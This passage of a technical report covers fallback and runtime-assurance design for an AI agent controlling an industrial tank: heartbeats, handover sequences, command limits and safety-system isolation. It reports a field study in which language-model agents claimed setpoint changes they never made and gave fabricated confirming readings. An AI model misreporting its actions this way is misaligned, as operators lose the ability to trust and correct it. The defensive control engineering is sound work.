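A watchdog timer starts mode shedding if a signal called the heartbeat doesn't arrive in time. A useful heartbeat for the tank has to show that a recent level reading reached the agent, that the model used it, and that the resulting command came back to the PLC. For example, the PLC can attach a new number to every reading. The agent runtime returns that number only with a command that the model computed from that reading, and the PLC restarts its timer only when a recent number comes back.

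A heartbeat sent every 2 seconds by a small separate program would show only that the program was running, and it could continue for hours after the model had hung. A gateway that sends the heartbeat for the agent would be worse, because the signal would continue even after the operator had cut the agent off.

Products may also differ in what restarts the timer. Yokogawa's controller requires the computer to renew the value. In *EDC Block Modes (RCAS?)*, a thread on a user forum for Emerson's control systems, one answer describes a timer that runs out if the value doesn't change. If that is literally true, the timer would run out on a working agent that kept sending 50% to a steady tank. The PLC's numbers change every time, so they don't have this problem.

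The timeout has to be long enough to tolerate ordinary message loss. The agent sends a command every 2 seconds, or 43,200 a day. If the network loses 1% of them at random, the needless handovers work out as follows:

| Commands missed in a row | Timeout | Needless handovers |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 s | About four a day |
| 3 | 6 s | One every three weeks |
| 4 | 8 s | One every six years |
| 5 | 10 s | One every 600 years |

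The last row is too optimistic, because real losses come in clusters. A network switch that takes 20 seconds to restart would set off a 10-second watchdog every time. *PID Function Block* lists a timer set too low as a cause of unwanted shedding and advises increasing it.

The process sets the upper limit on the watchdog timeout. If the agent fails just after closing the outlet, the level rises by 5 cm during a 10-second timeout and by 15 cm during a 30-second one. Ten seconds is a reasonable choice for the tank, and 30 would be acceptable on a network with known short interruptions. The timeout must also be longer than the interval between the agent's commands. An agent that sends a command only every five minutes would need a timeout of more than five minutes, which is too long for a tank that can trip in 200 seconds.

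A watchdog doesn't check whether a command is correct. When the agent wrongly closes the outlet at 2.0 m, it passes every check because it has received the reading, computed an answer and sent it on time. An attacker who controls the agent would also have good reason to keep the heartbeat going. The level and behavioural alarms are therefore still necessary.

The watchdog is a safeguard if the operator blocks the agent at the gateway but forgets to switch control to the level controller. The heartbeat stops reaching the PLC, which triggers the handover about 10 seconds later.

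### Bumpless transfer

A transfer is bumpless if the command to the valve doesn't jump when one controller replaces another. The tank's standby controller is a proportional-integral (PI) controller, a PID controller without the derivative term. The family is extremely common. Åström and Murray (2020), in *Feedback Systems*, cite a 2002 survey of more than 11,000 controllers in refining, chemicals and paper, in which 97% of the regulatory controllers used PID. The PI version computes the valve opening as

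u = Kp·e + I

Here u is the opening in percent, and e is the height of the level above its setpoint, in metres. Kp is the gain, 20% per metre for the tank. I is the integral term, which changes at a rate of Kp·e/Ti, so it grows while the level is too high and shrinks while it is too low. Ti is the integral time, 2,000 seconds, a slow setting that avoids oscillation.

At the moment of the switch, the level can't jump, so Kp·e can't either. The integral term is the only part that the engineer is free to choose. For the valve to stay where the agent left it, u must equal the agent's last command:

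u_last = Kp·e + I, so I = u_last − Kp·e

Suppose the level is 0.2 m above its 2.0 m setpoint and the agent has the valve at 55%. The proportional part is 20 × 0.2 = 4%, so the integral part must be 51%. The valve then starts at 55%, with the level falling by 0.5 mm per second. The level reaches the setpoint in about 11 minutes and dips about 6 cm below it before settling.

Now suppose the controller still holds an I of 40% from a day when the inflow was only 0.08 m³/s. The opening becomes 4 + 40 = 44%, so the valve closes by 11 percentage points at the switch. Outflow falls to 0.088 m³/s, and the level, already too high, starts to rise by 0.6 mm per second. The integral term slowly corrects this, but the level first climbs to about 2.38 m. This is above the 2.3 m alarm, so the operator might well conclude that the agent was still interfering.

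A standby controller that runs without being connected to the valve can do even worse. If the agent deliberately keeps the level at 2.2 m, the standby controller's integral term grows by about 7 percentage points an hour. After seven hours it would have risen from 50% to 100%, and a handover would suddenly open the valve fully. Engineers call this integral windup. The PID instruction in Rockwell Automation's *Anti-reset Windup and Bumpless Transfer From Manual To Auto (PID)* freezes the integral term once the output reaches its limit, but the term can still climb from 50% to 100% before that happens.

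The usual remedy is tracking. A controller block from MathWorks, which makes engineering software, has a tracking mode in which it adjusts its own integral term so that its output follows another signal. Sala (2023), in *Controladores PID con "tracking mode"*, gives an equation for this and includes recovery from a failure among the uses of smooth transfer. In the tank's notation, the integral term changes at the rate

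Kp·e/Ti + Kt·(u_valve − u)

where u_valve is the command actually going to the valve and Kt sets the speed of tracking. With Kt at 1 per second, the second term removes about 63% of any gap every second. The standby controller is then always within a few seconds of the right value of I, without anyone having to calculate it during an emergency.

A product described as bumpless may not behave exactly like this. In *What Is the Definition of PID Bumpless Transfer*, the engineer Brian Hrankowsky reports that he has seen two definitions in use. A buyer should ask in particular what happens to the setpoint, because some controllers can make it follow the measured level while they are in manual. A tank handed over at 2.2 m would then stay at 2.2 m, which is harmless at that level. But if a faulty agent had driven the level to 2.7 m, the new controller would keep it there.

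### When the last command was harmful

A bumpless transfer starts the valve where the agent left it, so it is only appropriate if the agent's last command was reasonable. Suppose the agent wrongly closes the outlet valve and the level controller takes over 93 seconds later, with the level at about 2.47 m. The controller's proportional term is 9.3%, so a bumpless transfer sets the integral term to −9.3% and the valve starts fully closed. It then opens by only about 0.1 percentage points per second. The tank trips about two minutes after the handover, with the valve 12% open, roughly 15 seconds later than if the valve had stayed closed.

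The controller should instead start from a value of I that the agent's recent behaviour couldn't have affected. Tracking can't provide this value because the tracker follows the valve down to zero within seconds. The PLC could store the average valve opening over an earlier period, such as the hour that ended ten minutes before. For the tank in normal running, this average is 50%. The controller's output is then 50 + 9.3 = 59.3%, and the level starts to fall as soon as the valve has opened.

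In this deliberate bump, the tank's valve takes 10 seconds to open, which is the handover time in the budget. Opening a valve that fast on a long pipeline could cause a damaging pressure surge, and the equipment downstream has to be able to handle the flow.

At the switch, the PLC can choose between the two by comparing the agent's last command with the opening that the stored value would give. In the earlier example these were 55% and 54%, so a bumpless transfer is fine. With the outlet closed, they are 0% and 59%, so the valve should move. A threshold of ten points would separate these cases, though the exact number is a matter of judgement. A patient attacker could shift the stored average by moving the valve slowly over several hours, so the engineers should also set fixed limits on that average.

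### The full sequence for the tank

The table shows the response, starting from the agent's wrong command. It uses the time budget's alarm and 30-second countdown, and a gateway that applies a block within a second.

| Time | Step | Level |
|---|---|---|
| 0 s | The agent wrongly closes the outlet | 2.00 m |
| 60 s | The alarm sounds and the countdown starts | 2.30 m |
| 90 s | The countdown ends and orders the cut | 2.45 m |
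| 91 s | Block: the gateway refuses the agent's new commands | 2.46 m |
| 93 s | Hand over: the last queued command has passed, and the level controller takes the valve | 2.47 m |
| 103 s | The valve reaches about 59%, and the level has just peaked at 2.49 m | 2.49 m |
| By 120 s | Revoke: staff or a prepared script end the agent's credentials, sessions, delegated rights and scheduled commands | 2.47 m |
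| By 180 s | Isolate: the operator closes the agent's zone if the evidence justifies it | 2.41 m |
| By 300 s | Confirm: the operator checks the gateway log, the valve and the level | 2.32 m |

Blocking the agent comes first, so that two controllers don't command the same valve. The handover to conventional automation comes next because the level is still rising. If the operator uses the switch wired to the PLC, both happen on the same cycle. Revocation can wait half a minute because the gateway is already refusing the agent, but it has to follow soon in case the agent or an attacker has another route around the gateway. Isolation disturbs more of the plant and needs stronger evidence.

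At 300 seconds, the level should be about 17 cm below its peak. If it has hardly moved, either the valve isn't in the position the PLC commanded or something else is wrong with the flow.

This order suits an agent that is doing harm while a working controller stands by. Other situations call for a different one:

- If the fallback is a person at a hand valve, the person should confirm that they are ready before anyone blocks the agent, provided that its current commands are tolerable.
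- If the plant is removing a healthy agent as planned, the handover comes first and should be bumpless.
- If an attacker may control the gateway, the operator should turn the wired switch and then isolate at once, because the gateway's block may not hold.
- If the level controller needs a signal from outside the zone, the plant has to replace that signal before closing the border.
- If the agent may have changed the program in the PLC, the level controller is suspect too. The operator then needs a manual control that bypasses the PLC, or a trip.

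When the process is near its limit, there may not be time to complete any handover sequence, and an orderly shutdown is then better than a handover that finishes too late.

### Google's cooling systems

Google had most of these elements in place by 2018, when an AI system took direct control of the cooling in several of its data centres. According to *Safety-first AI for autonomous data centre cooling and industrial control* (Gamble and Gao, 2018), the cloud-based system read thousands of sensors every five minutes, predicted how possible actions would affect energy use, and sent the best ones to the data centre. A local control system checked them against its own limits before carrying them out.

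About half of the eight safety mechanisms that Gamble and Gao list concern the fallback. If the AI violated a safety constraint, the system automatically failed over to "a neutral state", and it smoothed the transfer to prevent sudden changes. On-site rules and heuristics served as the backup, and operators could leave AI control at any time. The automatic failover came seven years before CISA and its partners recommended thresholds for returning to non-AI systems. Gamble and Gao don't report how often the failover happened or how well it worked, so their account is stronger evidence of a sound design than of its performance.

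A later project by Google, its AI company DeepMind and the building-equipment firm Trane provides better evidence. In *Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning*, Luo, Paduraru and colleagues (2022) tested a similar algorithm on the cooling plants of a university campus and a mixed-use commercial building. The engineers modified each building's management system so that it could switch safely between the AI and its normal rule-based controller, called the Sequence of Operations. They alternated control between the two daily for three months to compare them fairly. The AI used 9% less energy than the rule-based controller at one site and 13% less at the other.

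Each site must have gone through dozens of handovers, far more than most fallbacks go through. But these were planned transfers from a working agent, so they don't show what would happen after a harmful command. Luo and colleagues also excluded the two hours after each handover from their comparison, because the effects of one controller could carry over to the next. Even when the commands don't jump, the process can take hours to settle under the new controller.

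Before the experiment, the engineers tuned the rule-based controllers to make the buildings ready for AI. This tuning improved the fallback and also gave the AI a stronger baseline to beat. Other plants could do the same when they install an agent.

The agent could also give up control itself. According to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026), it returned control to the Sequence of Operations when none of its available actions was safe. Luo and colleagues placed 59 constraints on the agent's actions, which in some instances combined to leave it with no permitted action. For the tank, an agent in that position should explicitly request a handover, which is quicker than waiting for the watchdog to time out. The survey describes the two buildings as field experiments, not a lasting rollout.

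### Yokogawa's chemical plant trial

For the 35-day trial at Yokkaichi, Yokogawa integrated the AI with the plant's existing control system. It also worked out with JSR, the plant's owner at the time, how staff would respond if the AI malfunctioned, but the announcement doesn't describe those responses (Yokogawa, 2022).

*Summary of Reliability Assessment Practical Examples* (2021), by the Liaison Council of Three Ministries on Disaster Prevention of Petroleum Complexes, describes an earlier stage of the project, when the AI only advised the operator and its outputs had to stay within a range that matched the equipment's safe operating specifications. Such a limit also helps with handover. If the process can tolerate every permitted command for a while, holding the last one until a person arrives is much less risky.

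The fallback at Yokkaichi depends on that person, because the conventional controls never fully managed the two valves. In Yokogawa's *"A world's first" is now routine*, a plant employee says that a human can't operate both valves at once, as the AI does. Returning to manual control would probably be safe because the column changes slowly, but it would give up some of the steam savings and take up an operator's attention.

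During the 35 days, several operators called to ask whether they could stop the AI, because it was moving the valves in ways they hadn't thought of. None of these calls led to a manual takeover, and the operators have since become comfortable with the system. But they felt they had to ask before stopping it, and in a process as fast as the tank there would be no time to call.

According to Yokogawa (2023), the same AI model remained usable after the plant was modified during a maintenance shutdown. Staff have since been building a new model and expect to go back to the current one if the new one fails. Returning to an older model is a reasonable response to a bad update, but it wouldn't help if an attacker had compromised the computer that runs both.

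Hydrocarbon Engineering's *Aramco and Yokogawa announce major AI milestone* reports that at Aramco's Fadhili plant, Yokogawa again connected its agents to the existing production control system so that they could use the plant's safety functions. Control Global's *Aramco and Yokogawa commission autonomous-control, AI agents* (2025) describes several agents at Fadhili that coordinate with one another. If an operator removes one, the others may keep acting as though it were still there. With four agents, an operator could remove any of 15 combinations. Unless a plant has tested these combinations, it is probably safer to return everything the group controls to conventional automation.

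### Losing the model provider

The tank's agent uses a model that a supplier hosts, so it can become unavailable even when nothing is wrong at the plant. If the service is available 99.9% of the time, it is down for nearly nine hours a year. If each outage lasts an hour, the fallback has to take over about nine times a year, roughly 100 times as often as the compromise rate assumed earlier. At $20,000 for each handover, this would cost about $175,000 a year. Outages are therefore likely to be the main reason the fallback is used, and they give the plant regular evidence of whether it works.

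An agent's behaviour during an outage depends on its runtime. If the runtime stops sending commands, the watchdog hands over control in 10 seconds. If it repeats the last answer or works through an old plan, commands keep arriving even though no model is monitoring the level. The numbered readings reveal this because the runtime has no new answer from the model to attach them to.

Some runtimes can switch to another supplier's model when the first one fails. This keeps an office assistant working, but for the tank it amounts to installing a different controller without testing it. The level controller is the better backup unless the plant has tested the substitute model as thoroughly as the original.

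Governments may also order a provider to stop. *Preparing for an AI 'kill switch'* (McEachran, 2026) reports on several bills in the US Congress, including the AI Kill Switch Act of July 2026, which aims to make developers throttle, suspend or shut down AI systems that risk causing catastrophic damage. A plant could lose its agent under such an order even if that agent had caused no problems.

Throttling might be harder to handle than a shutdown. If the model took 8 seconds to answer instead of one, the agent would still be running, but its commands would be based on old readings. With the outlet closed, the level rises by 4 cm in those 8 seconds. The PLC should reject any command based on a reading older than a few seconds, and hand over to conventional control if too many commands arrive late.

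If the operator knows in advance that the agent's model will be shut down, they can hand over control while the agent is still working and then revoke its access. An unannounced shutdown removes the agent from every plant that uses the model at the same moment. A company with a dozen waterworks might have one person who could take over any of them by hand, but not all twelve at once, whereas feedback loops already in place at each plant can take over at all of them simultaneously.

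An agent that runs on site is less exposed. In February 2023, Yokogawa began offering its control AI for edge controllers, which are industrial computers close to the equipment. An agent running on one shouldn't need a remote model for each command, but a supplier could still withdraw its licence or stop supporting the software. An outage usually ends within hours, but an order to shut down the agent could keep it off for months. To prepare for that, the plant needs a fallback that can run through changes of season and feedstock, and someone responsible for keeping it tuned.

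## How can the plant be kept in a condition that the fallback can handle?

While the agent is in control, the plant has to stop it from driving the process further than the fallback can correct, because cutting it off after that is too late. In the tank's handover sequence, the level controller takes over the valve at 2.47 m and the level peaks 2 cm higher. If the handover began at 2.99 m with the outlet closed, the tank would trip even if the gateway blocked the agent instantly, because the valve needs several seconds to open and the level would be only 1 cm below the trip point.

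### The recoverable range

The recoverable range is the set of plant conditions from which the fallback can still keep the process within its limits. For the tank, a condition includes the level, the valve position and the inflow. At 2.99 m with the valve 60% open, the level is falling and the tank is safe, but with the valve closed at the same level, a trip is inevitable.

To define the range exactly, let x be the plant's condition and let L be the set of conditions that respect every limit. Let φ(t; x) be the condition that the plant reaches t seconds after the fallback takes over at x. The recoverable range is then

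R = {x : φ(t; x) is in L for every t ≥ 0}

*Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) uses essentially this definition and illustrates the difference between L and R with a car two feet from a wall, travelling at 100 miles per hour. The car hasn't hit anything, so it is still in L, but it can't stop in time, so it isn't in R.

The range depends on the fallback as well as the plant. If the inflow has just jumped to 0.15 m³/s, the outlet valve must be 75% open to hold the level. The level controller described earlier, starting from its stored value of 50%, would open the valve to only 70% at the trip level. A fallback that also opens the valve fully whenever the level is above 2.6 m can recover from conditions that the controller alone could not. The calculations below assume this extra rule.

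### The Simplex architecture

The best-known method for keeping a plant inside its recoverable range is the Simplex architecture, which switches between a high-assurance and a high-performance control system (Crenshaw, 2008). Lui Sha set it out in a 2001 paper, "Using Simplicity to Control Complexity". The work began with a 1995 report by Sha, Rajkumar and Gagliardi, *A Software Architecture for Dependable and Evolvable Industrial Computing Systems*.

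*Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns* (Sha, 2008) explains the principle with two sorting programs, a fast one that is too complex to verify and a slow one that has been proven correct. A small checker lets the fast program rearrange the items in a list, but not change them, and then confirms that the list is in order. If the fast program is late or wrong, the slow one sorts the list. The output is always correct and usually arrives quickly.

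It is harder to check a valve command than a sorted list, because nobody may know the best opening. Simplex instead checks whether the fallback could still recover the plant after the command. For the tank, the steps could run as follows:

1. The agent proposes a valve opening.
2. A monitor, which is a small program in the PLC, reads the level, the valve position and the inflow.
3. The monitor calculates which conditions the plant could reach before the monitor can next act.
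4. If all of them lie within the limits and the plant would still be in the recoverable range at the end, the command goes through, even if it looks odd.
5. Otherwise the level controller takes over the valve.

*A Simplex Architecture for Hybrid Systems using Barrier Certificates*, by Yang, Islam and colleagues, proves that the switching condition in steps 3 to 5 keeps a plant safe indefinitely if the plant starts in the recoverable range and the model of it is correct. The paper applies the condition to a simulated water tank whose level had to stay between 0 and 11 units. The recoverable range was 0.04 to 10.97, almost everything the limits allow, and took just over a second to calculate. But the model included no outside disturbances, so a real tank would need wider margins.

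Sha's industrial example is the Boeing 777, which has a sophisticated flight controller and a simpler one based on control laws that had served the Boeing 747 for more than 25 years. While the sophisticated controller is in use, the aircraft should stay within conditions where the simpler one can keep it stable. Sha also requires that faults in the complex part can't corrupt the simple part. An agent with permission to edit the PLC's program breaks this requirement, because it could rewrite both the monitor and the level controller.

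Engineers call this wider family of methods runtime assurance. It has very probably saved at least one life. In May 2016, according to Hobbs and colleagues, a student pilot lost consciousness in an F-16, which then dropped more than 9,000 feet in under 10 seconds. An automatic system rolled the aircraft level and pulled it up.

### The latest moment to switch

The time budget allows 35 seconds for the cut and 10 seconds for the handover. If the outlet is closed and inflow is normal, the level rises by 0.225 m in those 45 seconds.

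The budget assumed that the valve opens during the handover. If it instead starts moving only after the 45 seconds are over and takes 30 seconds to open fully, it will be half open after another 15 seconds, when outflow matches inflow. During those 15 seconds the level rises at an average of 2.5 mm per second, which adds about 0.04 m. The total rise is then about 0.26 m, so someone or something must order the switch by the time the level reaches about 2.74 m. An order at 3.0 m would come almost a minute too late. If a 30-second countdown precedes the order, the alarm must sound by the time the level reaches about 2.59 m.

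For an inflow of q cubic metres per second, a delay of D seconds and a valve that takes T seconds to open fully, the total rise in metres is

qD/20 + q²T/8

This holds as long as the inflow doesn't exceed the valve's capacity of 0.20 m³/s.

| Inflow | Rise during the 45 s | Further rise while the valve opens | Latest level for the order |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 m³/s | 0.225 m | 0.04 m | 2.74 m |
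| 0.15 m³/s | 0.34 m | 0.08 m | 2.58 m |
| 0.20 m³/s | 0.45 m | 0.15 m | 2.40 m |
| 0.22 m³/s | 0.50 m | The rise never stops | None |

In the last row, the fully open outlet passes 0.20 m³/s and the other 0.02 m³/s stays in the tank, raising the level by 1 mm per second. The tank trips after about 17 minutes if the level starts at 2.0 m, or about 33 minutes if it starts at 1.0 m. A lower threshold delays the trip but can't prevent it, because the recoverable range is empty while the inflow stays that high.

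Something other than the outlet then has to change. The fallback could slow the inflow pump, or the plant could limit inflow to 0.20 m³/s while the agent is in charge. *A Tutorial on Autonomous Fault-Tolerant Control Using Knowledge-Grounded LLM Agents* (2026) includes a similar case in a simulated chemical reactor. As deposits build up on the cooling surface, the cooling valve opens further until it is fully open. After that, only a lower inflow can keep the temperature down.

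The range also has a lower limit. If the agent opens the outlet fully at normal inflow, the level falls as fast as it would rise with the outlet closed, so the order must come by the time the level drops to about 0.26 m to keep the tank from running empty.

A shorter delay allows a higher threshold, which gives the agent a wider operating range. A monitor inside the PLC that checks every 2 seconds and switches to the fallback on the next cycle avoids most of the 45 seconds, so the threshold could be about 2.95 m. With a delay of more than about 190 seconds, the threshold would fall below the normal level of 2.0 m, and the agent couldn't be allowed to close the outlet at all.

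### Rapid switching back and forth

If the monitor returns control of the valve to the agent as soon as the level drops below 2.74 m, and the agent still commands a closed outlet, the level rises and the fallback takes over again. The two controllers could alternate like this for hours, with the level close to the trip and the valve constantly moving. Hobbs and colleagues call this chatter and warn that it can wear out actuators.

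One remedy is hysteresis, which means using different thresholds for switching to the fallback and switching back. The fallback might take over at 2.74 m and return control to the agent only below 2.2 m. This works well if the agent is working properly and a burst of inflow caused the problem, but a faulty agent would repeat the same cycle more slowly.

The other remedy is a latch, such as the "no return" setting, which keeps the fallback in control until a person restores the agent's connection. The tank could use hysteresis the first time the monitor orders the switch and a latch if the monitor orders it again the same day. If anyone suspects a compromise, the tank could use the latch immediately.

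### Limits on what the agent can command

The monitor needs a model of the plant. Limits on the command itself are simpler, and they reduce what the monitor has to handle. The settings in the table are illustrative, and "points" are percentage points of valve opening.

| Limit | Setting for the tank | Effect | What still gets through |
|---|---|---|---|
| Allowed range | Opening between 30% and 80% | From 2.0 m, the worst command trips the tank after 500 s instead of 200 s | A wrong opening inside the range |
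| Rate of change | At most one point per 2-second command | Closing the valve from 50% takes 100 s | A slow, steady drift |
| Interlock (a rule that blocks an action under set conditions) | No opening below 50% when the level is above 2.5 m | The agent can't close the outlet of a nearly full tank | Anything, if the level reading is false |
| Quota | At most 200 points of total movement per hour | Limits wear from hunting | A single large move |

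Combining these limits with the monitor helps the agent too. If the agent can't close the valve below 30%, the level rises by only 0.09 m during the 45-second delay and by less than 1 cm while the valve opens. The order can therefore be given at a level of up to about 2.90 m instead of 2.74 m.

These limits must not apply to the fallback. If the inflow fell below 0.06 m³/s, a minimum opening of 30% would slowly drain the tank, and the level controller would have to close the valve further than the agent is allowed to. Refusing a command leaves the valve where it was, so if the agent uses up its quota with the outlet at 40%, the plant should start the fallback.

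The plant has to enforce the limits outside the agent, because the agent may not follow an instruction in its prompt. The gateway can enforce them, but the PLC is a better place to do so because its limits also apply to commands that bypass the gateway.

*Narrow and Deep* (Joo and Kim, 2026) tested such limits on a real plant in South Korea that supplies very dry air to a test chamber. Language-model agents changed setpoints in 14 live runs, and a fixed layer of code checked every command. The code let the agents change only one setpoint per run and limited that setpoint's range, the size of each step, the hourly and cumulative change, and the time between changes.

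The layer refused 25 of the 61 commands that reached it. Fifteen named a setpoint that wasn't allowed in that run, nine exceeded the cumulative limit and one was too large a step. Joo and Kim hadn't told the agents which setpoint was allowed or what the limits were, so the 41% refusal rate doesn't mean the agents were malfunctioning. They still reached the target in 12 of the 14 runs.

The agents' own reports were much less reliable. In at least four runs, they reported setpoint changes that they had never made. One agent sent no commands for more than three hours but reported five changes during that time, and for four of them it gave readings that supposedly confirmed the change. A monitor should therefore take its data from the plant and never from the agent's account of its actions.

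Another reason an interlock needs live data is that the same command can be safe at one moment and dangerous the next. In *The Limit Is in the Input, Not the Model*, Taukoor, Wang and Shankararaman (2026) built 15 pairs of cases and asked four language models whether to allow the command in each case. Both cases in a pair had the same command, but the machine's condition meant it should be allowed in one and refused in the other. For example, opening a mixing tank's inlet was acceptable when the tank was half full but not when it was 96% full.

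None of the models could reliably tell the paired cases apart without being given the machine's condition, even when they had the safety rules. When they were given the condition, the best model got 13 of the 15 pairs right and the worst got none. The models were small ones that can run on a plant's own computers, so the scores are weak evidence about the strongest models. But no model of any size can tell two cases apart if it receives identical input for both. A short program that applied the rules directly got all 15 pairs right, which was guaranteed because the same rules defined the correct answers. Where engineers can write a limit as a rule, they have little reason to let a language model apply it.

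### A safety system that the agent can't reach

All these thresholds assume a working trip at 3.0 m. If the agent could raise the trip to 3.5 m or disable it, a mistake anywhere else could cause an overflow.

The SIS should therefore have its own level sensor and controller, as well as the dedicated wire to the inflow pump. The agent, its server and the gateway should have no network path that can write to the SIS, though the SIS can still send its readings out. The agent also shouldn't be able to request a bypass, which plants sometimes use to keep a trip from acting during maintenance.

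In 2017, attackers used malware known as TRITON to reach the safety system of a refinery in Saudi Arabia. According to the US Department of Justice's *Four Russian Government Employees Charged in Two Historical Hacking Campaigns*, they designed the malware to stop the safety system from working while everything appeared normal, which would have let them damage the refinery and injure people nearby. Instead, the malware caused a fault, and the safety system shut the refinery down twice. This account comes from an indictment, and no court has tested its allegations.

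*Cyber Risk to Mission Case Study* (Jeffries, Saravia and colleagues, 2022) reports that the refinery lost production and revenue because of the shutdowns. The company's usual support for the safety system didn't recognise the first failure as an attack, and security specialists found the intruders only after further failures. The company also hadn't properly separated its safety network from the rest of the plant. The refinery avoided physical damage because the malware failed, which another plant can't count on.

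Jeffries and colleagues also recommend protection without software, such as relief valves, walls that contain spills and safety logic built from relays. The tank could have a float switch that cuts power to the inflow pump through a relay, and an overflow pipe that leads to an empty basin, neither of which an agent can reprogram.

### Tests on learned and language-model controllers

Research on runtime assurance for AI controllers has grown quickly, but few of its tests resemble a working plant. The 2026 review *When control meets large language models* finds that tests of language models in direct control rarely involve large, safety-critical or highly nonlinear plants.

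The most detailed process test, reported in *Safety-Gated Agentic Supervisory Control on a Coupled Distillation Benchmark* (Rosenthal, 2026), used a simulated distillation column. A language model set the column's purity targets every five minutes. Before each change, a gate copied the column's current state, simulated the next 30 minutes and checked the result against nine constraints. If the simulated column violated any of them, the gate blocked the change and kept the last accepted target.

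Rosenthal added up how far purity strayed from its target over time. At two operating points away from normal, the gate cut the worst result from 11.46 to 0.77 and from 9.48 to 0.60. A conventional predictive controller scored about 0.38. The gate intervened in none of 120 checks at the normal operating point and in about a fifth of the checks at the other two.

Three details qualify the result. The gate made its forecasts with a copy of the simulation that stood in for the real column, so its model was almost perfect, and no real plant will have a model that accurate. The worst errors came when the agent abandoned the purity specification, and changing one line of the prompt stopped that behaviour. Without the gate, the agent had about a third of the predictive controller's error when moving the column to new targets far from normal operation, but about ten times the controller's error when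 it only had to resist disturbances.

In a larger set of 250 runs, 534 of the gate's 590 interventions occurred where the purity specification was exactly at a safety limit. Even a well-behaved agent couldn't operate there without triggering the gate. The tank would have the same problem if its normal level were 2.74 m.

Some systems check plans in a similar way before using them. *From Detection to Action* (2026) describes language-model agents that plan responses to faults in a process plant. The system checks each plan against interlocks, operating limits and the plant's dynamics, and uses a safety fallback if no plan passes. In *An LLM-Assisted Multi-Agent Control Framework for Roll-to-Roll Manufacturing Systems* (2025), every controller change the model proposes must first pass a simulation, which includes a limit on how abruptly motor torque can change.

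Much of the other work concerns vehicles and robots, whose fallback can be to stop. *SAFTER* (2026) tests whether a machine could brake to a stop without a collision, and *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (2025) relies on its simulated car being safe once stopped. The tank has no such resting state while liquid is flowing in, so these results apply only partly.

### Imperfect models, false readings and lost performance

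The most serious objection to runtime assurance is that the recoverable range is only as accurate as the model used to calculate it. If the inflow is really 0.11 m³/s instead of 0.10, and an ageing valve takes 60 seconds to open instead of 30, the highest level at which the order can still be given in time drops from 2.74 m to about 2.66 m. Engineers can allow for errors of this size by calculating the threshold from the worst plausible values.

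No threshold is early enough for some faults, such as a blocked outlet pipe, which the monitor won't detect unless it also measures the outflow. Yang and colleagues state that Simplex isn't intended to tolerate hardware failures. Such cases still need the independent trip, however good the monitor is.

False readings are a separate problem. *Towards Safe World Models* (2026) warns that a monitor can fail along with the agent if both use the same corrupted data. The second level sensor suggested earlier can help, and so can checking the level reading against the flow and valve readings. With the outlet closed and normal inflow, the level must rise by 0.30 m per minute, so a steady reading can't be right. An attacker could still pass this check by falsifying the flow and valve readings to match the level reading, but that is harder than falsifying the level reading alone.

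Cautious limits also reduce performance. Yang and colleagues note that a rough estimate of the recoverable range makes the monitor switch unnecessarily. The review *Backup-Based Safety Filters* (2026) identifies a related weakness in three common methods. Because they evaluate the main controller by what would happen if the backup took over, they can block a command that would have turned out well.

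Operators may turn off a protection system that intervenes needlessly, leaving the plant without it. During the development of the F-16 system, one pilot said that a single false pull-up would probably lead pilots to turn it off. The designers therefore set it to act as late as possible, and counted an intervention as a nuisance if it came with more than 1.5 seconds to spare.

The tank can follow the same approach by shortening the delay. Moving the monitor into the PLC does this, and raises the threshold from 2.74 m to 2.95 m without making a trip more likely. Telling the agent its limits should also reduce refusals. *Synergistic Simplex* (2026) describes an earlier design, Neural Simplex, in which the safe controller passes some information to the complex one to avoid unnecessary fallbacks.

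For a tank that normally runs at 2.0 m, the remaining cost is small. It is much larger for a process that is most profitable close to a limit, as many columns and reactors are, and these may be the processes where operators hope an agent will help. If realistic margins leave the agent too little room to be useful there, the plant needs a faster fallback or more spare capacity, or conventional automation should do the job instead.

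## When can people run the process by hand?

A person has to take over when conventional automation can't fully control the process, as at the Yokkaichi column, or when the agent may have altered the PLC's program. How well this works depends largely on how fast the process changes and how recently that person has run it by hand.

### Three kinds of manual control

Plant staff use "manual" for three arrangements. An operator can set the valve opening from a screen in the control room, use a panel beside the equipment, or turn the valve itself with a handwheel (for electrical equipment, operate a breaker by hand). They depend on different things:

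| Form | Agent lost | Network lost | Controllers lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control-room screen | Works | Usually fails | Fails |
| Local panel wired to the PLC | Works | Works | Fails |
| Local panel wired directly to the valve | Works | Works | Works while the valve has power |
| Handwheel or hand-operated breaker | Works | Works | Works |

The operator screen is the most convenient way to run the process by hand, but it is also the first to be lost. An attacker who has taken over the supervisory system can also use it. Panels that are wired differently may look identical from the front, so a plant that relies on one should check its wiring.

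A handwheel still works after almost any failure, but it is slow. Suppose the tank's outlet valve needs 200 turns from closed to fully open, and a person manages 30 turns a minute. Opening it halfway takes 200 seconds, during which the level rises by 0.5 m. Walking 140 m to the valve first takes 100 seconds and adds another 0.5 m. Someone who set off when the outlet closed, with the level at 2.0 m, would get the valve half open just as the tank tripped.

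The person at the wheel also needs to disconnect the valve's motor or air supply, or the PLC may drive the valve back. They need to see the tank level too, and a gauge glass on the side of the tank is enough for that. A display that takes its reading from the PLC isn't adequate if the PLC itself may be compromised.

### Which processes people can hold

With the outlet at 50%, a 10% rise in the inflow raises the level by 0.5 mm per second. At that rate, the level takes 10 minutes to rise from 2.0 m to the 2.3 m alarm. A person who checks it every five minutes and adjusts the valve slightly can therefore keep the level steady all day, much as the Yokkaichi operators once did with their column.

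Unstable processes are different because errors grow on their own. In a reactor that produces its own heat, a small rise in temperature speeds up the reaction, which produces more heat. If the rise doubles every minute, an operator who checks every five minutes could find that one degree has become 32. Responding faster is of limited help because the operator also has to judge the size of each correction before its effect is visible.

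In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge accepts manual shutdown if the process can be left for several minutes while the operator works out what is happening. Failures that develop within a few seconds need a reliable automatic response. If that is impossible and the consequences of failure are unacceptable, Bainbridge advises against building the process.

Even a slow process can be impractical to run by hand if its equipment is spread over a large area. If each well takes half an hour, including travel, one person can visit 16 in an eight-hour shift. ADNOC plans to extend its control system to 500 wells, and visiting each of them once per shift would take more than 30 people. Half an hour is optimistic for offshore wells.

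### How many people it takes

For a plant with many loops, a rough estimate of the people needed on shift is

N × a / (T × f)

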